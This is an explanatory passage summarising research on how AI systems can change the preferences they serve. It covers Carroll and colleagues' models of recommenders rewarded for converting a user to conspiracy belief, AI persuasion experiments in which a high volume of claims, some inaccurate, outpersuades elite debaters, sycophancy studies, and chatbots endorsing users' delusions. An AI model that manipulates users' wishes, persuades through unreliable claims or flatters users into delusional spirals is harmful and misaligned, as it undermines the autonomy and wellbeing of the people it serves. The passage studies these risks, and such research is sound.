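In most assistance games, the parameter θ that describes what the human wants is fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the AI system's actions can change it. Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she judges outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step, the system takes an action *a* in situation *s*, and the next situation and cognitive state are drawn with probability *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*). Each cognitive state has its own payoff function *R*_θ, so the same person can judge the same action differently when her cognitive state changes.

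In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. In his natural state, he values being shown one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who values being shown the next one at 100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. Suppose that being shown nothing is worth 0 to the natural Bob. The value of showing him conspiracy theories for ten rounds depends on which of his wishes count:

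| Wishes used to judge each round | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the time | 800 | 0 |
| Those he had at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Those he has at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

Judging each round by Bob's wishes at the time rewards the system for converting him, because one bad round is followed by nine good ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly use this objective. A system that looked only one round ahead would have no incentive to convert Bob, but they find that shorter horizons can create other incentives to influence people.

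Judging by his future wishes makes the incentive even stronger. Carroll and colleagues give a related example in which Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. A system trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead. She would then be satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

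Serving Bob's past wishes protects him if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a believer, the system will show him conspiracy theories forever. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial wishes could similarly encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would have come to question on his own. Developers risk this lock-in when they fit a payoff function to people's judgements once and then train a system to maximise it.

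A more cautious objective might allow influence only if every version of the person would approve. The natural Bob could then veto his conversion, but a patient who now rejects therapy could also veto a change he would later welcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often permits only inaction.

The mathematics does not determine which changes are legitimate. If exercise sessions, which Bob hates until he gets used to them, replaced the conspiracy theories, the numbers would be the same, but many people would approve of the influence. Consent in advance does not always determine legitimacy either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. They are still cautiously optimistic, because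 people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes should count.

### How far AI systems move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI system. One group of persuaders consisted of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

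| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced | AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. These debaters did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Restricting the AI systems worked better. Their replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited the replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI systems lost their lead over the coached debaters.

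The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Listeners could barely tell when a partner was making inaccurate claims. This suggests they treated the volume of claims as a sign of a strong case, much like a receiver who counts the same evidence twice. These findings also support the word limits that Kenton and colleagues imposed on their AI critic.

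The results don't prove that listeners broke Bayes' rule. A correct reasoner's probabilities do not move in one direction on average, but these results concern agreement with a policy, which is not a probability. Some listeners may also have learned new facts.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

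Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI systems' effect on people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to cause the lasting change of wishes that Carroll and colleagues describe, but an assistant that talks to someone every day could renew its influence before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated persuasion on the same subject, or persuasion by a partner the listener already trusts.

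*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found some evidence that training on user approval does not make flattery steadily worse, although Chandra and colleagues cite evidence that people reward agreeable answers. Advice from an AI system about as sycophantic as the average of 54 others on the market made people's choices less polarised, and users rated a version prompted to flatter more as less useful and less enjoyable. The paper also found no clear trend towards more sycophancy across the language models it compared. But the experiment changed the prompt and did not train a system on approval, so a system that learned which kind of flattery each user likes might get better ratings.

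Evidence about long relationships comes mainly from records of conversations that went badly. In the chats studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, which is consistent with the feedback loop in the simulations. But because these conversations were selected for containing delusions, they cannot show how common such spirals are or whether the users would have developed delusions anyway.

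There is even less evidence about users who know what an AI system is aiming for. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' study is simulated and wants only the truth. They describe two real users who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. They also cite studies in which some people who noticed flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or desirable. If users enjoy the agreement itself, a warning about the system's aims may change their beliefs about the chatbot without giving them a reason to stop listening.
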